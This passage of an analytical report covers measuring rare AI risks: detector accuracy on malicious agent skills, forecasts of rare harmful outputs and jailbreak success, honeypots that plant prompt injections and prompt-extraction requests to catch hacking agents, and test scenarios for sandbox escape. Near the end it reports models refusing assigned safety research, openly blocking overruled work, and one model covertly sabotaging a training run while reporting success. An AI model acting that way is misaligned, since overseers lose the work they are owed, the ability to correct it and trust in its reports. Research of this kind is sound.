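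This problem affects existing scanners less because nobody trained them on the set. But AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner both used GPT-5.4-mini in these tests, and the same model had helped select the prompt-injection skills. Attacks whose effects it failed to detect were less likely to be in the test. That could have raised both scanners' scores, though perhaps not by much, since the model had judged the agent's responses, not the skill files.

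One could check for such traces by having the generator rewrite harmless skills without adding an attack and seeing whether detectors flag them. The dataset Skill-Inject comes close to this. Its malicious skills are 20 harmless ones with attacks inserted, and the originals serve as the comparison, so the two groups differ only in the inserted material. The detectors that Yang and colleagues ran with language models caught 65% to 95% of the attacks and, by my calculation from their scores, flagged at most four of the 20 originals, so they must have been responding to the attacks themselves. Cisco's rules, run without a model, caught none of the attacks.

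### When the real samples come from one campaign

Constructed attacks may be a better test than the available real ones, even if they are somewhat unrealistic. In the MalSkillBench collection, 86.6% of the real skills deliver malware, and two accounts published 81% of them. A test on those skills is realistic but mostly covers one kind of attack. VirusTotal caught nearly all the real malware-delivery skills but only 3 of the 33 that steal credentials. A registry that chose VirusTotal for its 87.9% detection rate could miss most attacks if attackers switched to stealing credentials.

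This is a good reason to use constructed attacks when choosing a detector for the next campaign, but it doesn't make the full score of 21.6% a better estimate of the share of real attacks VirusTotal catches. The researchers filled the cells roughly evenly, which attackers have no reason to do. During the malware campaign, 87.9% would have been a much closer estimate.

Wide coverage is also of little use in cells where the samples are unrealistic. If generated credential thieves are much more obvious than real ones, adding a hundred of them doesn't show whether a detector would catch real ones. Comparing generated and real samples in the few cells that have both can indicate how much to trust the other cells. VirusTotal's results for malware delivery show that generated and real samples can differ enormously.

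### Sensitivity by attack type

A constructed set works best for estimating sensitivity to one kind of attack at a time. For example, Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier for the model Claude Fable 5 blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is useful for that technique but doesn't show how well the classifier blocks others.

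The estimates become imprecise when the types are narrow. MalSkillBench has about 30 generated skills per cell. If a detector catches all 30, it could still miss up to 10% of such attacks by the rule of three, and the true uncertainty is greater because one model wrote all 30.

Overall sensitivity also depends on how common each type is among real attacks. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of generated code attacks and 74.8% of generated prompt injections. If nine in ten real attacks used code and the rest used prompt injection, its overall sensitivity would be 96.8%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 77.2%. The constructed set can't show the real proportions, because its makers chose how many attacks of each type to include.

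The researchers also chose the share of malicious skills, which is 49.6% in the full test because they collected 4,000 harmless skills to go with 3,944 malicious ones. They could have generated twice as many attacks without changing anything in the registries, so no constructed set, however realistic, can provide a base rate.

A constructed set can contribute to an estimate of the base rate if somebody also scans a real registry. With sensitivity s, false-positive rate f and base rate b, the share of skills that the detector flags is s × b + f × (1 − b). Rearranging gives

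b = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

The constructed attacks supply only s, the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags. The overall share flagged has to come from the registry, and f, the share of harmless skills flagged, has to be measured on harmless skills typical of that registry. When attacks are rare, small errors in f cause large errors in the estimate of how many skills are malicious. Suppose AI-Infra-Guard flagged 16% of a registry. With the MalSkillBench figures of 86.6% for s and 15.5% for f, the estimate would be about 0.7%. If f were 15%, the estimate would double to 1.4%, and if f were 16%, it would be zero.

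The value of f in that calculation comes from the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, all of which had passed the registry's screening. Their popularity may have raised f, as it probably did in the test of MalSkills, while the screening may have lowered it by removing skills that scanners tend to flag. The value could plausibly be half a point too high or too low.

Real traffic, by contrast, has realistic proportions but no labels, so Zhang and colleagues used a stronger classifier as the reference. Claude's self-assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that this classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it rated high priority. These figures measure agreement between two detectors, so they don't reflect harmful conversations that both missed.

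## Forecasting rare model behaviour from small tests

A registry scan that finds no malicious skills yields only a count of zero, but a language model test that finds no harmful behaviour can yield more. Before a model writes each token (a word or part of one), it computes a probability for every token it could write. Testers can therefore often measure the probability of a harmful answer that the model didn't give, and use it to estimate how often a behaviour will occur even if it never occurred in testing.

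### The probability behind a refusal

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, based their forecasts on the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour when the model answers it once. If only one fixed sentence counts as harmful, testers can calculate this probability exactly by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. If many different answers would count, they have to ask the same question many times and estimate the probability from the share of harmful answers.

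A single refusal is weak evidence of how likely a model is to answer the same request harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token, but 74.0% of them harmfully at least once when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

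A few queries often account for most of the risk. Suppose 9,999 queries each have a 1 in a billion chance of eliciting a harmful answer, and one more has a 1 in 10 chance. That one query contributes 0.1 expected harmful answers, about 10,000 times as many as the others combined. A forecast therefore usually depends on the highest elicitation probabilities rather than the typical ones. However, Jones and colleagues found that many low probabilities can add up to a high overall risk in a large deployment.

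### Extending the tail

As a model receives more queries, the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to rise. Jones and colleagues forecast this rise using extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three known distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the one called the Gumbel distribution. The share S of queries that score above ψ then follows a nearly straight line at the top of the range, once one takes its logarithm:

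ln S = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to S = 1/n, and convert the score at that point back into a probability. About one query in n will have an elicitation probability above this value.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same proportion. In this invented example, the first two rows come from 1,000 test queries. The exponent falls by a third between them, from 9 to 6, so the forecast reduces it by a third with each further tenfold increase.

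| One query in | Has an elicitation probability above | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−9 (1 in a billion) | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10^−6 (1 in a million) | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^−4 (1 in 10,000) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−2.67 (about 1 in 460) | Forecast |
| 1 million | 10^−1.78 (about 1 in 60) | Forecast |

The testers would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers, yet they could forecast that a deployment of a million queries would include one query with a 1 in 60 chance of producing harm. The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the exponent shrank by a fifth each time instead of a third, that chance would be about 1 in 1,200.

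Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy. A model's training loss falls predictably with more computing power, and they suggest that drawing more queries works like a search that improves in a similar way. The forecasts' accuracy is better evidence for the distribution than this analogy.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The first tests, on misuse, used 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers measured how likely two Claude models and their base versions were to produce one fixed harmful sentence per question, or a key word in it. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for as many as 90,000.

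The second set of tests concerned misaligned actions. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for ordinary uses such as sales or medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that it chose the misaligned option.

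Jones and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, and so extrapolates from typical queries. These are the average errors, converted from a log scale into factors:

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries that make the key word likely | 6 | 4,500 |
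| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

Larger test sets reduced the factor-of-50 error. When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the harmful sentence were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. The small errors for misaligned choices are less impressive than they look, because some system prompts in the test had already made the misaligned choice likely. When no system prompt in the test had made that choice more than 50% likely, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

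A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as useful to an attacker if it contained the key word. Their forecasts were again off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When the highest probability passed 50% only in the larger set, they had forecast this 75% of the time.

Keyword matching is a loose test for whether an attack succeeded. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 responses to each of a set of unchanged requests. Keyword matching counted every request as a successful attack, while a language model judge counted half of them.

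Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test set. They expect the line to continue further, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating across six orders of magnitude, twice as many as they checked.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) got worse results on real prompts. They used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, each of the eleven models had some deployment sizes at which the forecast was too low. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Jones and colleagues always used at least 100 queries, and choosing the worst size makes the errors look larger, but it is worrying that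 the forecasts were too low.

One likely reason for such errors is that a small test can miss a whole kind of query. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret and tried to extract it. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so 44 random prompts have an 87% chance of containing none, while 891 have a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the 44 contain none, a line fitted to them reflects only the ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its riskiest queries lie closer to the line. On the toxic prompts, a version of this fine-tuning that barely changed the model cut the squared error by about two thirds.

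### Measuring each query with fewer samples

Jones and colleagues mostly used fixed sentences because sampling takes a lot of compute. If a query produces harm once in 10,000 answers, testers need about 10,000 samples to see it once. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed with importance sampling, in which testers sample from a different source where the event is common and then correct for the difference.

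They first make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the pattern in its internal activations that is associated with refusing. They sample answers from this version, and a judge, itself a language model, marks each one as harmful or not. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

estimate = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under the original / probability under the unsafe version]

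Suppose the original model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version does so half the time. In the simplest case, each harmful answer gets a weight of 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 samples from the unsafe version would be harmful, and the estimate would be 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the chance of seeing no harmful answers would be 95%.

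The correction works poorly if the unsafe version rarely writes the harmful answers that the original would write, because a few answers then get very large weights. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models, or switch to the original after the first few tokens, and choose the settings that should give the steadiest estimates.

Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out queries for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't confirm the smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one query to Phi-4. The method also requires access to the model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs no unsafe version of the model. It samples only from the original model and keeps shifting effort towards half-written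 answers that seem likely to end in harm.

### From single queries to a deployment

Let q be the chance that a random query exceeds some danger threshold, such as an elicitation probability of 1%. By the same reasoning as in the rule of three, the chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds the threshold is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If the chance q that a query is dangerous is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one dangerous query is about 9.5% in 10,000 queries, 63% in 100,000, and over 99.99% in a million.

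Angell and colleagues tested this formula on 7,725 queries, which they made by having the model Grok-3 rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways. They randomly assigned 30% of the queries to an evaluation set and the rest to a simulated deployment. For each threshold, they took q from the evaluation set, and the formula closely predicted the risk in the deployment set.

This test was much easier than the one by Jones and colleagues, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. The two sets were also closely related. If the researchers assigned each rewrite separately, the chance that all 25 versions of a request went into the deployment set was about 1 in 7,500, so the evaluation set contained another version of almost every "unseen" query.

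Angell and colleagues also took q from the observed queries, without extending the tail. If no evaluation query exceeds the threshold, q is zero, and the formula gives zero risk however large the deployment is. About 2,300 queries are far too few to measure a q of 1 in 100,000. An extreme-value forecast can estimate a q that small, as in the invented example above, where q is 1 in 100,000 for a threshold of 1 in 460.

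### Ordinary users and attackers

Both methods assume that deployment queries resemble test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study what happens when the two differ. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many risks, and suggest that developers build test sets from earlier usage or a small trial release.

OpenAI's experience supports this for ordinary users. The company replays recent ChatGPT conversations and has a new model write the next response, which gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in forecasting the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several releases. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), describes one forecast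 for GPT-5.4 that was 21 times too low, mostly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Without those differences, the largest error from using older conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. But OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so it would still need some way to extrapolate to rarer behaviour.

An attacker is a more serious problem because attackers search for the worst query instead of drawing one at random. Even a crude search can make a large difference. Grok-3 was only paraphrasing, but one of its rewrites of a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Llama-3.1-8B's elicitation probability from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. On 100 requests, Angell and colleagues compared the original wording with the most harmful of the 25 rewrites, sampling 100 answers to each:

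| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Jones and colleagues reply that optimised search also has flaws, since it can find queries so unusual that nobody would send them and can miss dangerous ones by looking in the wrong place or stopping too early. They recommend weighing the assumptions behind forecasts against those behind search.

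A failed search is weak evidence of safety. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its approach after each failed attempt. Even after its developers improved its instructions, it did worse than it would have by repeating the first step the same number of times.

Their point about unusual queries holds for ordinary users but not for attackers. If an attacker searches for and finds a query that would turn up once in a billion random draws, they can send it as often as they like, and other people can copy it. From then on, its frequency depends on how many people want to use it, which can't be estimated from any sample of earlier queries.

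Search also deliberately favours bad cases, so the share it finds can't be used directly to estimate how often they occur. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate this frequency by searching in stages. They draw random prompts, keep a fixed share with the most severe responses, generate similar prompts whose responses are at least as severe, and repeat. If each stage keeps a tenth, and 30% of the prompts after three stages cross the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. They used this method to study runaway and repetitive output, with as few as 200 prompts. But their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and they warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

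One can also forecast how an attacker's success will grow with the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues do this in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). They assume that each harmful request has a fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have failed every time after N attempts then falls roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α is estimated from the data. If 40% of requests have failed every time after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% will have done so after 1,000. Their forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

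The value of α depends on the attack, the model, the judge and the set of requests. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than another method on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A developer who has measured one attack method can forecast how its success rate will grow with repeated attempts, but has to measure again when attackers change methods.

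## Decoys, or honeypots, for attackers and for models

Forecasts of an attack's success go out of date when attackers change methods, so defenders also need to watch what attackers are doing now. They can do this with a honeypot, a decoy that has no legitimate use, such as a server that does no work or a password that opens nothing. Liu, Chen and colleagues used the same idea when they planted fake access keys in their sandboxes.

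Decoys suit rare harms because they avoid much of the base-rate problem. At a base rate of 0.16%, a detector has to pick out each malicious skill from more than 600 harmless ones. A decoy server has no customers or employees, so almost every login attempt is malicious. The exceptions come mostly from researchers, search engines that catalogue the internet, and people who mistype an address.

Researchers set decoys for outside attackers and for AI models. Attackers have to find a decoy by themselves, so nobody knows how many passed it by. Researchers present decoys to a model directly, so they know how many chances it had to misbehave, but not how often such a chance would come up in ordinary use.

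### A trap for AI hacking agents

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, put decoys online to find out whether AI agents had begun to hack computers on their own (Reworr and Volkov, 2025, *LLM Agent Honeypot*). The decoys imitated poorly protected servers that accept remote logins, and had ten internet addresses in various countries. To attract visitors, the researchers gave them domain names that suggested government defence work and had them listed on Shodan and Censys, search engines that hackers use to find targets.

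Nearly all the visitors to such a server are scripts, which try the same passwords and commands everywhere. To detect AI agents among them, Reworr and Volkov planted prompt injections in the login message, in the output of common commands and in some files. One was written as if it came from a language model's own user, and asked the model to enter a meaningless command before continuing its task. Another mentioned a secret command whose key was the name of the first US president. If a visitor complied, the decoy then asked for the instructions its operator had originally given it.

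A script can't answer a question in plain English, but a person can, so the researchers also timed the replies:

| Visitor | Follows the planted instruction | Replies within about 1.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Script | No | Usually |
| Person | Possibly | No |
| AI agent | If the injection works on it | If its model is fast |

A visitor had to follow the planted instruction to count as a possible agent, and also reply quickly to count as a confirmed one. Speed alone couldn't identify an agent because most scripts replied just as fast.

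In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 interactions, eight of them from possible AI agents. In one session, the visitor took a median of 1.7 seconds to reply but never revealed its instructions. In another, the visitor often took more than ten seconds between commands, and the researchers thought it was probably a person who had played along.

Eight detections in 8.1 million interactions is about one in a million, so the base-rate problem returns when the trap is used to detect AI agents rather than attackers in general. If the trap misfired on one interaction in a million, it would produce about eight detections even if no agent had visited.

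The trap's sensitivity is harder to judge. Reworr and Volkov calibrated it on hacking agents they built themselves with GPT-4o. In these tests, the message posing as the user worked better than a blunt order to ignore previous instructions, and agents were less likely to reveal their own instructions than to enter a command. The 1.7-second figure also comes from these tests. The tests can't show how often the trap works on other people's agents, which may run on models better at ignoring injected text. An agent whose model reasons at length before each command would respond slowly enough to look like a person. The researchers also say the trap isn't designed to detect people who use AI for narrower tasks, and it would presumably miss a script that a model had written.

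AI agents were a tiny part of the traffic at cheap, publicly visible servers in late 2024, even if the trap missed most of them. If it caught only one agent in 100, agents would still have been responsible for only about 800 interactions, or one in 10,000.

A group can account for a tiny share of the interactions but a larger share of the attackers. The project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, lists one address that made 156,368 attempts. Scripts can easily repeat themselves, so a count of interactions gives them far more weight than it gives to a careful intruder who visits once.

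The dashboard also has later counts, which run into December 2025. Subtracting the figures in the paper gives the totals for most of that year:

| Period | Interactions | Possible agents | Per million interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| About three months, to January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Rest of 2025, to December | 8,498,862 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Total | 16,629,593 | 14 | 0.8 |

The rate per interaction hardly changed, but the number of possible agents fell from nearly three a month to about one every two months. The decoys received much less traffic of every kind, perhaps because fewer of them were running, and newer models may have been less likely to fall for the trap, so the drop doesn't mean that hacking agents became rarer during 2025.

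The 14 detections also represent fewer than 14 independent events. They came from seven addresses, three of which produced ten of the detections. Two of those three addresses are almost identical, so they may well belong to one operator. All ten detections failed the timing check, which suggests that one or two curious people came back several times. Only three detections passed both checks, each from a different address, which is a rate of one in 5.5 million interactions.

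By 2026, companies such as Zenity Labs were also running networks of decoys that looked like AI services. An exposed AI service probably attracts people who want free use of a model or the data connected to it, while Palisade's servers attracted people looking for any computer they could take over, so the visitors come from different populations. These companies usually sell protection against the attacks they report, and outsiders can rarely check the logs. Their reports are good evidence that a kind of attack exists, but weaker evidence of how common it is.

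### Decoys during the PHP attacks

In October 2026, news of two flaws in the programming language PHP leaked before its developers had released a fix. A large share of the world's websites run on PHP, and the flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. Many people expected a wave of break-ins, and for about a week much of the evidence on whether it had started came from decoys.

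Attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell bug began before it was fixed. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, reports that Amazon saw attempts from October 17, four days before the fix. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the first attempt on the security company's decoys to about 16 hours before the fix. By October 22, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attempts.

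A decoy's design determines whether it can record a successful attack. OffSeq's decoys were too simple for any attack on them to succeed, so they could only record attempts. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, used decoys that ran real, unpatched PHP. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that 35 attacks had succeeded in running commands on Karimi's decoys by October 26. At that point, nobody had publicly confirmed a successful attack on a real organisation. Karimi pointed out that the decoys were configured to be unusually easy to attack, so the 35 successes showed that the attack could work, but not that it would work on an ordinary website.

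| Decoys | Period | Attempts | Addresses they came from | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeq | October 20–22 | – | 9 | None possible |
| Delft Threat Intelligence Lab | To October 26 | Over 50,000 | Over 600 | – |
| Karimi | To October 26 | – | – | 35 |
| GreyNoise | October 21–28 | 209,276 | 414 | 2 |

The last row comes from GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a running count by a company that operates decoys around the world. Both of its successes came from one address, and the first was on October 28, a week into the count. They amount to about one success per 100,000 attempts across all of GreyNoise's decoys. An attack could succeed only on decoys that ran vulnerable software, so this rate isn't the chance that an attack on a vulnerable website would succeed. GreyNoise classed another 30,163 sessions as reconnaissance, meaning that the visitor looked for the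 flaws without trying to use them. Counting these sessions as attacks would have overstated the number of attacks by 14%.

Also on October 28, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had used the flaws against targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls. Decoys had therefore given 11 days' warning of attempted attacks and at least two days' warning that an attack had succeeded. The huge number of attempts in between was a poor guide to the number of victims.

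Decoys also produced better labels than real victims did. Sophos, a security company, announced a successful attack and then withdrew the report. Unit 42 linked the flaws to an attack on a European government agency, but retracted the claim two days later because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in. Investigators of a real break-in have to work with whatever records the victim kept. Karimi had recorded everything, and could connect each incoming request to the program it started on the decoy. In the grading borrowed from epidemiology, those 35 attacks were confirmed cases, while the attack on the agency was at most a suspected case.

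### From a quiet decoy to an absent threat

Palisade's low count soon stopped reflecting the threat. On September 22, 2026, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. The centre noted that none of the weaknesses exploited in these incidents were new.

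Both findings can be right. Palisade counted agents as a share of all visits to its decoys, and its published counts stop nine months before the rise began. The centre described incidents at real organisations and gave no rate. A base rate measured before attackers have good tools is weak evidence of the rate afterwards, and the centre attributed the rise partly to cheap, capable open models.

But suppose that the decoys had still been quiet in October 2026. Whether that would have been reassuring depends on four shares, which one can multiply together:

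expected detections = active attackers × share who find the decoy × share who want what it offers × share who don't recognise it × share that the trap identifies

Anyone scanning the internet at random could easily find Palisade's decoys. Scanning 1% of all addresses would have given an attacker about a 10% chance of reaching at least one of the ten. An attacker looking for a way into a particular company would never come across them, no matter which search engines list them.

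A decoy also has to offer something an attacker wants. Running an agent costs money for every command, while a script is almost free, so a criminal has little reason to send an agent to a server with a weak password that a script could break into. Agents are more useful against targets that require some thought. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that attackers who go after better-protected systems may use more sophisticated methods that their decoys would not capture. They gave the decoys sensitive-sounding domain names to make them more attractive, but an experienced attacker might have wondered why a defence server was so easy to enter.

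This kind of trap is particularly vulnerable to being recognised, because the text that reveals the agent also reveals the decoy. Real servers do not show visitors messages addressed to a language model. A person who read the agent's log would see at once what had happened, and could tell the next agent to leave whenever it meets such a message. The researchers also based their decoys on an open-source program, so attackers can study how it differs from a real server.

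Suppose 10% of attackers find the decoy, half of those want what it offers, 70% of those don't recognise it as a decoy, and it identifies half of those who remain. It then detects about one attacker in 57. By the same reasoning as in the rule of three, recording no detections would be compatible with up to about 170 active attackers. If any of the four shares is zero for some type of attacker, there could be any number of attackers of that type.

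Defenders can measure the last of these shares by sending their own agents against the decoy, preferably agents built by people who don't know how the trap works. They can estimate the chance of being found by random scanning from the volume of ordinary scripts. They have no comparable way to measure what unknown attackers want. A quiet decoy is therefore most informative about crude, widespread attacks and least informative about an attacker who has picked a particular victim.

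### Tempting a model to misbehave

Researchers build a scenario around a decoy because they can't wait for a misaligned model to find one by chance. They give the model an ordinary job, simulated files and colleagues, and an opportunity to do something it shouldn't. They may also add a reason to do it, such as an instruction that conflicts with the model's apparent values. Nothing in the scenario is real, so the model can't do any damage, and researchers can repeat the scenario as often as they like.

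The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. Its report, *Investigating models for misalignment*, covers Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. AISI asked each model to help with safety research that would change the behaviour or autonomy of future models. A model acting to protect its successors could have sabotaged the work, for example by hiding a bug in a monitoring system or corrupting training data.

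AISI found no sabotage by any of the three, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the work, citing concerns such as involvement in their own training. An open refusal isn't sabotage, since the people in charge know the task wasn't done. Refusals do make the result less informative, because they don't show what the model would have done if it had accepted the task. If a model refused half of 300 tasks and sabotaged none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2% on its sabotage rate among the tasks it accepted, compared with 1% if it had accepted all 300.

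AISI also points out that a sophisticated model might sabotage only when confident of success. Such a model would be like the attacker who passes over a decoy because the offer isn't good enough.

A related study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), did find sabotage. They put models in charge of a training run at a fictional AI project. The model learned from old messages that it had objected to the experiment on ethical grounds and that the project leader had overruled it. They ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and another model sorted the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and concealed the interference in 11 of them. In one, it made the training run have no effect and then reported that everything had gone well. Kimi K2.6 concealed an action once, and the other ten models never did in their 200 combined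 runs.

Models interfered openly much more often. Claude Opus 4.5, whose early version had sabotaged nothing in AISI's tests, blocked or changed the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs but told the team each time. Whether this counts as a case depends on the definition. An agent that stops a project against orders is a problem for its operator even if it is honest about it, but open interference doesn't defeat oversight the way a concealed change does.

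Lynch and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank the models. They found the scenario by looking for failures and revising it against a few models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a model with a low score might fail as often as the others in a version tailored to it. The samples are also small, so a model that never concealed anything in 20 runs could still do so up to about 14% of the time.

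### Siren

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a much larger set of temptations that Anthropic built. AI agents often do ordinary work inside a sandbox, which can have weaknesses that nobody has noticed. Siren is designed to test what a model does when it has a chance to escape.

Each scenario gives the model a routine software task in a sandbox that the researchers have deliberately weakened. The bait, such as a file, a login credential or an imitation internet service, is outside the sandbox and would make the task easier. The instructions don't include permission to leave, and some add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the first, so the model can't reach anything real. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping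 Out of Its Sandbox*, 26 sandboxes combined with different tasks, bait and wording make more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, and every model faces the same ones.

杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, lists the three outcomes that Anthropic counts separately:

1. The model reaches outside the sandbox, or tries to.
2. The model uses something it finds there.
3. The model uses it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Anthropic calls this misaligned use.

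The four newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Their rates of misaligned use were at least 13 times lower. The table also gives results from a separate test that measured how often models used outside material in more than 1,800 scenarios.

| Model | Misaligned use in Siren | Use of outside material in the separate test |
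|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% | – |
| Mythos 5.2 | 0.6–1.6% | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.6–1.6% | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.6–1.6% | 5.1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 0.6–1.6% | – |

Anthropic was right to count all three outcomes. Publishing only the rates of reaching outside would have made the newest models look reckless, while publishing only misaligned use would have hidden that these models still test their limits in at least a fifth of scenarios. Reaching outside is ambiguous, like a skill that secretly counts its installations, because the model may be exploring, confused about its permissions, or about to do something worse.

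Anthropic also tried three remedies. The first described the sandbox in the model's instructions and listed six rules, including one to stop and report when the model needs something it doesn't have. This made models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. The second, a tool for reporting weaknesses, lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. The third checked each action before it ran. With all three, models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios, and only Mythos 5 still showed any misaligned use, in 0.1%.

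For the other five models, no misaligned use in 1,700 scenarios would give an upper bound of 0.18% by the rule of three if the scenarios were independent. But about 65 scenarios share each sandbox. If the correlation within each sandbox is 0.1, the 1,700 scenarios are equivalent to about 230 independent trials, and the bound rises to 1.3%. This bound applies only to scenarios like the ones Anthropic wrote.

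### From a rate under temptation to a rate in use

Anthropic says that Siren's results don't show how often these behaviours happen in real use. Every scenario contains a weakness and something tempting beyond it, which most real tasks don't. To get a rate in use, one would have to multiply by a quantity that Siren doesn't measure:

rate in use = share of tasks that offer the temptation × rate of misbehaviour when tempted

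Suppose a model misuses what it finds in 1% of tempting test scenarios. If one real task in 10,000 offers a similar temptation, the model will misuse what it finds in one task in a million. If one real task in 100 offers it, the rate is one in 10,000. An operator who knows the test result but not the share of real tasks that are tempting can't tell which rate applies.

Some parts of the temptation also had more effect than others. Removing the deadlines and warnings changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. But in five of the six models, the rate fell by 23 to 26 points when the researchers cut instructions that gave the model wide powers over its machine, or that asked for a thorough search and a record of what it covered. Anthropic could therefore have produced a much higher or lower average by using those instructions in more or fewer scenarios. A fair estimate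 would need to weight each type of scenario by how often real instructions resemble it.

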